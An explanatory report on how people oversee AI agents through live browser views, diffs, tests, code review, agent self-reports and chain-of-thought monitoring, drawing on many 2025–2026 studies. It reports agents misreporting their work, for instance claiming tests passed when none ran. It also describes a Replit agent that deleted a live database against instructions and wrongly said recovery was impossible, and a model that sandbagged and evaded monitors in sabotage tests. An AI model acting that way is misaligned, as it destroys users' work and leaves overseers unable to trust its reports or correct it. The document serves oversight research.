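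### What commercial browser agents show

OpenAI currently offers two different views. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, from OpenAI, describes a browser in which the user and ChatGPT can see the same page. The company's cloud browser runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user follows progress in the conversation and can ask for a link to take control. The agent keeps working after the user closes their computer, and pauses when it needs the user to sign in, answer a question or confirm an action such as a payment.

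An overseer can take control of a browser agent only if the interface works. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the reviewer being asked to take over and finding the screen frozen.

Google's Chrome agent, auto browse, marks the tab it is using with an icon, and the user can take over or stop the task at any time. 9to5Google (2026) also describes a glow around the tab and a side panel listing each step, and reports that users can visit other sites while the agent works. Although this makes it easy to look away, Google relies on users to watch the agent. It calls monitoring the most important protection against risk and holds users responsible for the agent's mistakes, including a wrong quantity in a shopping cart.

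Anthropic's Chrome extension relies more on automated checks. In its newer side panel, Claude by default screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Users can choose to approve every action instead.

ChatGPT agent went furthest in requiring people to watch, with a "watch mode" on certain sites that required the user's supervision. Feng, Kim and colleagues reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) and included watch mode among six design patterns that regulators could require. They also warned that people may watch without paying attention, like drivers who keep their hands on the wheel of a self-driving Tesla while their minds wander. OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser describes confirmations and takeover but no watch mode.

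The record left after a task also varies. ChatGPT agent's screenshots stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. For business customers, the logs available for compliance checks included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, so a compliance officer could learn that an employee had asked the agent to update a supplier's details, but not which fields the agent had changed.

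Google keeps the user's chats in an activity record, and the sites the agent visits appear in Chrome's history with a special icon. A history entry shows that the agent visited a shop, but not what it put in the cart.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which kept passwords out of the record. Feng and colleagues report that it also stopped taking them in watch mode. This protects privacy on banking and email sites, but those are also sites where an overseer would most want a replay.

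Products that do store images can store a lot. Anthropic warns that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation, and side panel sessions stay in the user's history. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, shared chats from its separate Gemini Agent include screenshots of the agent's remote browser, and anyone with the link can open them.

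### Four croissants

A live view helps only if the person watching can keep up with it. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) asked 14 employees of a technology company to design an interface for an agent that orders from a coffee chain's website. They used a prototyping tool called AgentUXlab to decide what the agent would show, then ran the agent on the real site. A chat panel next to the web page could describe each action, and the page could highlight the next click for five seconds before the agent made it.

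Although the participants watched closely, seven lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. One of the seven had turned off the highlights and did not realize that the agent had added four croissants to the cart. Another expected one item at checkout and was surprised to find four.

Part of the difficulty was that participants had to follow the clicks on the page and the text in the chat at the same time, and many missed quick actions such as adding an item. Seven paused the agent to catch up, and one gave up on the chat and watched only the page. More detail did not necessarily help. One participant who had asked for the maximum amount of information about each action found that it produced "way too much text", and also mistook the accessibility tree for the agent's reasoning.

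The study doesn't show how often people miss errors, because Liang and colleagues did not plant any or count how many errors the participants caught. The participants were also new to the tool and were controlling the researcher's computer over a video call, which probably made the agent harder to follow. Still, they were looking for problems in an agent they had just configured, so they watched more carefully than most customers ordering breakfast would.

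### When the page is out of date

Even a perfect replay shows only what was on the screen. Kadu and colleagues built test environments in which a stored value changes after the agent has read it. In one, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment using information from an email inbox, a calendar and a booking site. The site first showed the appointment's location. After the agent moved on to the booking form, the test program changed the location in the site's database without announcing it. The agent could still find the new location by reopening the original page.

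The agent attempted the same 16 bookings under three conditions, which differed only in what the site showed before the final confirmation.

| Shown before confirmation | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the location, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

With only the reminder, the agent followed the link in just one of the 16 runs.

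The result was even clearer in an earlier version of the test, where the agent succeeded in 0 of 10 runs when the site did not show the current location again and in 10 of 10 when it did. Kadu and colleagues treat that result only as a source of hypotheses, because it did not meet one of the conditions they had set in advance. It also did not show whether the agent had needed the new location or just a prompt to check, so they added the reminder.

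In a second test, a policy limit changed while the agent was processing an insurance claim. Opus 5 looked up the policy again and succeeded in all 10 runs without the current policy displayed on the approval page. The instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have encouraged it to check. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded once in 10 runs without that display and 9 times with it. These are small samples from an artificial workplace, so they are weak evidence of how often agents miss such changes in ordinary use.

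An overseer replaying one of the failed bookings would see the agent read a location, choose the matching clinic and confirm. The location was correct when the agent read it, and no later frame shows a different one. In one of the earlier runs that showed the current location, the draft booking named Northgate Main as the clinic, but a table below it gave the location as Riverside Annexe. Without that table, a person approving the booking would have had no more reason to object than the agent did.

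Kadu and colleagues keep separate records of the database, the pages the site sent, and the images and text the model received. These records helped them avoid blaming the model for a fault in the harness. In three of the earlier runs, Sonnet 5 appeared to ignore the updated location, but the harness had delivered it only as text.

The practical remedy for an overseer is to use the read-back from the refund example before the action rather than after it. Just before the agent confirms a booking, the harness can fetch the current location and show it next to the location the agent is relying on and the time the agent read it.

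## Diffs, tests and code review for coding agents

A coding agent mainly produces changes to files, and developers had good tools for tracking those long before agents existed. Version control software saves successive states of a project, called commits, and can compare any two line by line to produce a diff. The software computes the diff from the files, so the diff doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it changed.

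### What a diff shows and leaves out

Suppose a gym asks an agent to change the function that adds up each member's charges, so that it subtracts refunds and ignores cancelled charges. The diff might look like this, with a plus sign in front of each new line:

```
  def member_totals(charges):
      totals = {}
      for c in charges:
+         if c.status in ("refunded", "cancelled"):
+             continue
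          totals[c.member] = totals.get(c.member, 0) + c.amount
      return totals
```

The change is tidy but wrong, because `continue` skips to the next charge, so the function ignores refunds instead of subtracting them. A member who paid $40 and got all of it back still has a total of $40. A reviewer can find this bug from the diff alone, but only by following a refund through the code and comparing the result with the request.

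Omissions are harder to spot, because a diff highlights the lines the agent changed but not the ones it missed. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that strengthens the tests in a coding benchmark, gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. Developers who extended its `Permutation` class found that some operations returned objects of the original class. The correct fix changes all the internal code that creates these objects. An agent changed only part of it, leaving the underlying methods alone. The original tests didn't catch this because they covered only the common ways of creating a permutation.

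A diff also leaves out whatever the agent did outside the files. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) describes agents that deployed the wrong page to a live website, finalized a release without confirmation, and rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. The deleted work would not appear in a diff between commits, because no commit contained it. A diff doesn't show what the agent read either, so it would be the same if the gym's agent had tried out its function on real members' payment records.

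Diffs also leave out abandoned attempts. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,000 command-line sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final commits. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that studies of committed code therefore miss errors that someone caught and fixed before the commit. An overseer needs the action log to see the other 56% or the commands the agent ran.

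### What a passing test shows

An automated test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the output with an expected answer. One test of the gym's function might use an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $15, with an expected total of $40. The function would pass, and because this test runs every line of the function, a tool that measures test coverage would report 100%. With a $40 charge and a $40 refund, the function would return $40 instead of zero and fail, but the tests catch this bug only if somebody thought to write that second test.

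Even carefully chosen tests miss a lot. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues produced formal specifications, which are mathematical statements of what the code must do, for 500 real programming issues. When they checked changes written by Claude Opus 4.8, about a quarter of those that passed every hidden test still gave a wrong result for some input. Asking the model to write its own specifications didn't solve the problem, because only 56% of them passed an audit. Most of the rest covered only part of the required behaviour, which is also how tests tend to fall short.

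Coding agents often write the tests as well as the code. *SWE Atlas* (2026) checks these tests by deliberately breaking the code and seeing whether they fail. In one task, the benchmark replaced the body of a function that handles email rules with a line that returns zero. GPT-5.4 had written a test for a case where the correct answer was zero, so the test still passed. More generally, the agents tested what a function should do but seldom tested what it should leave unchanged.

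A failed test doesn't prove that the code is wrong either. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to validate one specific change, so a different but correct solution may fail.

An overseer needs to see which tests ran and what they checked. The results should come from the program that runs the tests, since agents sometimes claim that tests passed when they did not. The overseer also needs to see the diff of the test files, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it.

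Some researchers have proposed that people review tests and similar statements instead of the code, so that they have less to read. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tried a version of this with 86 Python programmers. Each saw ten short functions, every one paired with an assertion, a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's result. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Explanations in plain English did not help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation.

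### What a pull request adds

A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into a project's main version. Its page shows the diff, a description of the change, any automated test results and the reviewers' comments. A description written by the agent is a self-report, not independent evidence.

Reviewers can object to problems that tests don't measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 agent-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. METR estimates that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The estimate adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects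 had merged. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to comments, so the fraction rejected may well be lower for current agents in ordinary use.

### A refund bug that passed the checks

The gym's bug is a simplified version of one that Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted in an experiment for *Looks Fine to Me*. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each used a coding agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task. In another it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the pre-merge checks, a set of tests that participants could run but not read. In the third it failed visibly, with failed checks and a comment that pointed to the problem.

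The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in round one and 18 of 35 in round two, or 39% overall. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the required checks, so few of the misses came from not checking further. The table shows where the process failed in the 43 tasks where the defect survived, and its last column applies each stage to the refund bug.

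| Where checking broke down | Tasks | With the refund bug, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the pre-merge checks alone | 6 | Submitting the code once the checks pass |
| Checked only in general terms | 23 | Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to "check" its code |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 | Trying a cancelled charge |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | Seeing $40 after a full refund and accepting it |
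| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Rewriting the refund logic incorrectly |

In 29 of the 43 tasks, the participant never examined a risk specific to what the code was supposed to do. One participant recalled running some test cases and the pre-merge checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capitalization, tested that, and saw the code fail.

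Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had missed a defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 missed defects, or 79%. Time spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing what they had found. The six beginner programmers resolved 17% of their silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

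In the second round, participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but they targeted them better and recognized the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Learning which bugs they had missed may have taught them what to look for, though practice could also explain the improvement. Reviewers at work rarely get such feedback within an hour.

Dissanayake and colleagues also measured how often participants resolved a silent defect after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, and it fits the idea that a failure makes people alert and a single success relaxes them again. But the 9% comes from only six people, and the 50% is not much higher than the 39% of silent defects that participants resolved before a visible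 failure.

The overall catch rate also depends heavily on the study's choice of bugs. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund bug, but only one of 12 noticed that the code for a class timetable merged back-to-back classes into one. Because four of the six tasks contained a defect, participants had far more reason to be suspicious than most people reviewing an agent's work.

### Shortcuts in everyday review

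Many professionals, like the participants described above, stop when the checks pass. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four forms of oversight work, based on interviews with 17 developers, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week or more. Before a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into pieces small enough to test separately. Some watched the agent as it worked, but this was rare, partly because small tasks finish quickly. Most of the oversight they described was review after the agent had finished.

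That review is hard because developers are reading code they didn't write, and there is a lot of it. Each time the agent fixes something, it may also change other parts, so the developer has to review everything again. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him or her to know exactly how the code worked. Others used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had actually done.
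- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code at all.
- They skimmed, for example by looking over the names of new functions or the agent's summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, and said: "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

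Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That seems right for a prototype. For code that handles payments, the results from SWE-Proof make the second shortcut look risky. The fourth removes scrutiny of such code where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. They took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers.

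### Failures that developers objected to

Tang and colleagues studied what happens when developers notice a problem. They collected 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass removed unsupported cases, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human experts judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

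The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, misreported its own work in 23%, and written faulty code in 18%. (An episode could belong to more than one group.) A reviewer who reads the diff only for bugs would miss much of what developers complain about. To notice a broken instruction, the reviewer needs to see the instruction alongside the diff. Some instructions also concern conduct that leaves no trace in the files, such as waiting for approval before marking a task as done.

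Only 9% of episodes had a resolution visible in the conversation. In 91% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3%. These figures probably understate how well agents correct themselves, because Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer pushed back, which excludes bugs the agent fixed before anyone complained. The data also leave out failures that developers never noticed or quietly fixed themselves, so the study can't show what share of errors people catch.

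Most episodes only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust. In about 8% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. The model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample, so the exact counts are uncertain. Nine of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes affected the project's wider state, such as its releases, or external systems, where a diff is least likely to help. Such damage made up 39% of damaging episodes for agents that run from the command line, against 14% for agents built into a code editor.

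### Reviews of real pull requests

Many agent-written pull requests have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites that study's figure of 61.4% with no recorded human review. Some developers may have read the code before merging it but left no comment. Both papers use AIDev, a collection of agent-written pull requests on GitHub that mostly date from the first half of 2025, so their findings describe older agents.

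Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 4.5% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days. Over a shared period and within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The true share of defective changes must be higher, since this method counts only bugs that someone noticed and fixed within a month. The agent that wrote the original change also opened the fix in 70% of cases, but this doesn't show whether the agent or a person found the problem.

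Other studies of merged code reached similar conclusions. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran an automated code checker on 1,210 merged agent bug fixes and concluded that being merged is not a reliable sign of quality. Most of the issues the fixes introduced were signs of poor design, while bugs were less common but often severe. Rabbi (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related changes and found that projects merged many with weaknesses such as injection flaws, which let attackers slip commands into a program's input. Rejections were often due to inactivity or missing tests.

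None of these studies shows what share of defects human reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many defects the merged code contains. Some of the bugs that reviewers missed were detectable, though. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 64% of a set of bugs that people had found only after merging.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify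 approving more and commenting less. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not directly measure code quality.

Developers report being stricter with AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues found that 61% wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. If they had unresolved doubts, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one. There is some evidence that reviewers act this way in practice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations, found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code, though longer discussions don't necessarily catch more bugs.

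Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. The experiment varied how complex the code was and whether a label named a human or an AI as its author. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers would probably catch more errors if agents submitted smaller, simpler changes than if the changes were labelled as AI-written.

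## Plans, reasoning and summaries written by the agent

An agent writes up to three kinds of text about its own work. Before acting, it may write a plan. Between actions, it may write reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, to work through the problem. When it finishes, it writes a self-report. An overseer can check all three against the action log, because the model doesn't write the log.

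Suppose the agent fixing the gym's billing code plans to read the function, change it and run the tests. It reads and changes the function but never runs the tests, then reports, "I fixed the function and the tests pass." The plan and the report agree, and only the log shows that no test ran.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a text, and faithfulness is how well the reasons in it match what actually produced the behaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats them as separate properties, and a text can have either without the other. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question after reading a note that a professor favours option C, and the note decides its answer. If the model writes a tidy derivation of C that never mentions the professor, its reasoning is legible but unfaithful. If it writes "prof C, own B? wk, go C", its reasoning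 is faithful, but few people could follow it. Unfaithful text is harder to notice than illegible text because it can look normal.

### One action in eleven

To find out how much of an agent's work its self-report conveys, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with agents, and 83% of them used Claude Code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took the agent's last message as its report, used a language model to split the report into claims, and matched each claim to at most one log entry. For a log *L* and a report *R*, omission is the share of log entries that no claim refers to:

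Om(*L*, *R*) = 1 − (entries in *L* that match a claim in *R*) ÷ (all entries in *L*)

In a longer session, the gym's agent might read files 12 times, make 4 edits and run 4 commands, which produces 20 log entries. If it reports that it changed the billing function, added a test and ran the tests, its three claims match three entries, so omission is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85.

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, mean omission was 0.906, so reports referred to 9.4% of actions on average. Much of the omission is due to the reports being short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, which could match at most 7% of those actions. Many actions are also not worth reporting. In the web tasks that Zhang and colleagues marked by hand for HANSEL, only a quarter of the steps were needed to check the result. Readers have to take the unreported actions on trust,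 but even a good report would leave out many of them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored the list against the log with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed actions that were right) and recall (the share of logged actions on the list). The mean F1 was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. A fifth is probably too high, because F1 is higher than recall whenever precision is higher than recall. In the gym example, a reader would infer two edits and one command, which would give a precision of 100%, a recall of 15% and an F1 of 0.26.

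An agent's leaving things out of its report was only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove its code. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

Counting the missing actions doesn't show whether they matter. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model use different records of the same 37 coding tasks to answer 4,799 questions about failures, progress, risks and decisions.

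| What the model could read | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including reasoning | 92.7% |

When Xu and colleagues asked the agent itself the questions, it scored 93.6%. An overseer could therefore get most of the missing information by asking the agent, but would first have to know that there was something to ask about. In one task, the agent discovered that changing a password on some websites could cause a server error when the user next visited from another device, but its progress reports did not convey this.

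Most of the missing information was detail about things the reports did mention. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program but didn't identify the two test scripts or explain what each one did. Adding the evidence behind a missing fact raised the scores by 19 percentage points, while only mentioning the fact made no detectable difference.

### Drift toward the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble the agent's plans more than its actions. They reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. LCS (longest common subsequence) is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, even if other steps come in between.

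Divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) ÷ |*P*|

Repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) ÷ |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) ÷ |*R*|

In the short gym session, the plan was to read, write and run. The log contained only the read and the write, and the report implied a write and a run. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 0.33. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

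On average, agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps. The median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair scores tended to be higher in sessions that diverged more from the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55), and in the sessions that diverged most, reports did tend to resemble the plan more.

Part of that correlation is built into the formulas. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. Repair can be positive only when there is some divergence. The scores in the most divergent sessions are therefore better evidence of drift than the correlation is. They are coarse, because the median report has only four claims, and they don't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

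Agreement between an agent's plan and its report is poor evidence that the agent followed the plan, but some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on such agreement.

### "All tests pass"

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 99 claims from reports with the logs by hand to check whether the claims were true, which omission does not measure. The table shows four of the claims.

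| Claim in the report | What the log contained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through test files, but no test run | Unsupported |
| "Pushed changes to remote" | Edits and a status check, but no push | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands to inspect automated checks, but none to create a pull request | Unsupported |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, edits, a commit and a push | Supported |

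The hand check was meant to validate a language model that had judged about half of all the claims in the study, and the model failed. It judged 67% of the 99 claims to be supported, while the human coder found only 36% supported. The model accepted 37 claims that the coder rejected, and rejected only 7 that the coder accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall verdicts. The omission figure is less affected, because a model that is too lenient would match too many actions to claims, and the true omission rate would be even higher. The 36% is not an estimate for all claims, because the sample contained only claims that simple matching rules could not settle.

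*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate. One researcher compared 435 reports, also from SWE-chat, with the records of the preceding work, and another verified the judgments. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%.

Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims from cases where a user challenged the agent and it conceded. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Often it had done real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request had not changed. Another pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. An overseer who looked only for a passing test or health check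 would have accepted both reports. Sorting out such a problem took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of the agent's time.

Agents can also misreport damage they have caused. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission. Lemkin published parts of his conversation with the agent, and Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion. The agent admitted the deletion to Lemkin but told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

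### Reasoning that leaves out its causes

An agent's reasoning can show why it is about to do something, which the log and the self-report cannot. This is useful only if the reasoning includes what actually influenced the agent.

To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers often ask it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint toward a particular answer. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. Their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models were least likely to mention a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%).

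The rates depend on the method. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart. The tests also used exam questions instead of agent tasks, and all of the models are older than today's leading ones. The tests still show that reasoning can look complete while leaving out the deciding factor.

Tests that use hints mainly detect justifications that a model constructs after settling on an answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other ways reasoning can be unfaithful. First, a model may need to produce the text to reach its answer even though the words don't reflect the computation. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether performance falls as expected. Second, a model may hide information in its choice of words. If so, rewording the text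 without changing its apparent meaning should worsen performance. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers publishes results from a full set of such tests.

### The case for reading it anyway

Reasoning can be useful without being completely faithful, as long as it contains enough for a reader to detect the problem. This property is called monitorability. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that evidence about a model's internal workings and success at monitoring don't always match. In one experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, although seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In another, the researchers found internal signals that influenced the models' answers about security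 flaws, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common outcome.

The main argument for reading an agent's reasoning is that some tasks are too complicated for a model to complete without writing out its steps. If an agent has to work out how to get around a restriction, those steps should appear in the text. In practice, access to reasoning often improves monitoring substantially, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026). *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors that saw only a model's actions or final answers did much worse than monitors that read its reasoning. In several examples, the reasoning made an explicit link to a planted cue, but the final answer left it out.

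Davies and Bearman also cite an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions. OpenAI has said its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the system was not running at the time.

The argument gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Davies and Bearman add that it can complete a much wider range of tasks than before without written reasoning. Gizmodo's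 *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

OpenAI also reports some reassuring results. It found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because that reasoning revealed less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

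Monitorability also depends on training. Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing a model for particular content in its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that, on three safety benchmarks, suitable training made it easier for monitors to predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning.

An agent's written reasoning gives an overseer better grounds for suspicion than for trust. If the agent writes that it will skip the tests and report that they passed, the overseer has a strong reason to check, but the overseer still needs to look for the test run in the log even when the reasoning contains nothing of the kind.

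### What products show

Many overseers cannot read an agent's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the access developers offered in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic returned the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings, and some of its most capable models returned no reasoning by default. Google displayed reasoning in one of its developer consoles but was less clear about access through its API.

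Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to restrict access to the full reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving full access to qualified outsiders, such as independent evaluators and governments. That would help to verify developers' claims, but it wouldn't help a company find out why its own agent deleted a file.

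The records that developers keep may contain almost no reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gives an idea of what readers miss when they see only the answer. Young took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint.

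| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share found only in the reasoning ranged from 20% to 95% across models. Young's method may exaggerate the difference, because reasoning is usually much longer than the answer and his search words included common ones such as "pattern" and "source".

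A summary gives overseers less than the full reasoning but more than none, and how much it preserves is uncertain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which readers predicted whether a model's answer was correct. How much the summaries and the full reasoning helped depended on how capable the readers were and whether they could see the original prompt.

### Linking claims to log entries

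Some researchers have built tools that make each claim in an agent's account easier to check, rather than trying to make the account more complete. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and copies the session's transcript. Ordinary software first turns the messages, tool calls and results into records. A language model then groups these into steps and phases and adds labelled links between them, such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". A reviewer can start with a claim in the final report, follow the links back to the files and commands behind it, and open the original records.

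In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. After its first version passed the tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and wrote a test for it. The final diff showed a single finished function, while LEDGER showed which test run covered which behaviour.

Because a model infers the links, Kim and colleagues call the graph "an audit aid rather than a source of truth". They demonstrated it on two sessions and did not measure whether it helps people find errors. A model as lenient as the one in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study might well link "All tests pass" to a search through test files, which would make a false claim look better supported.

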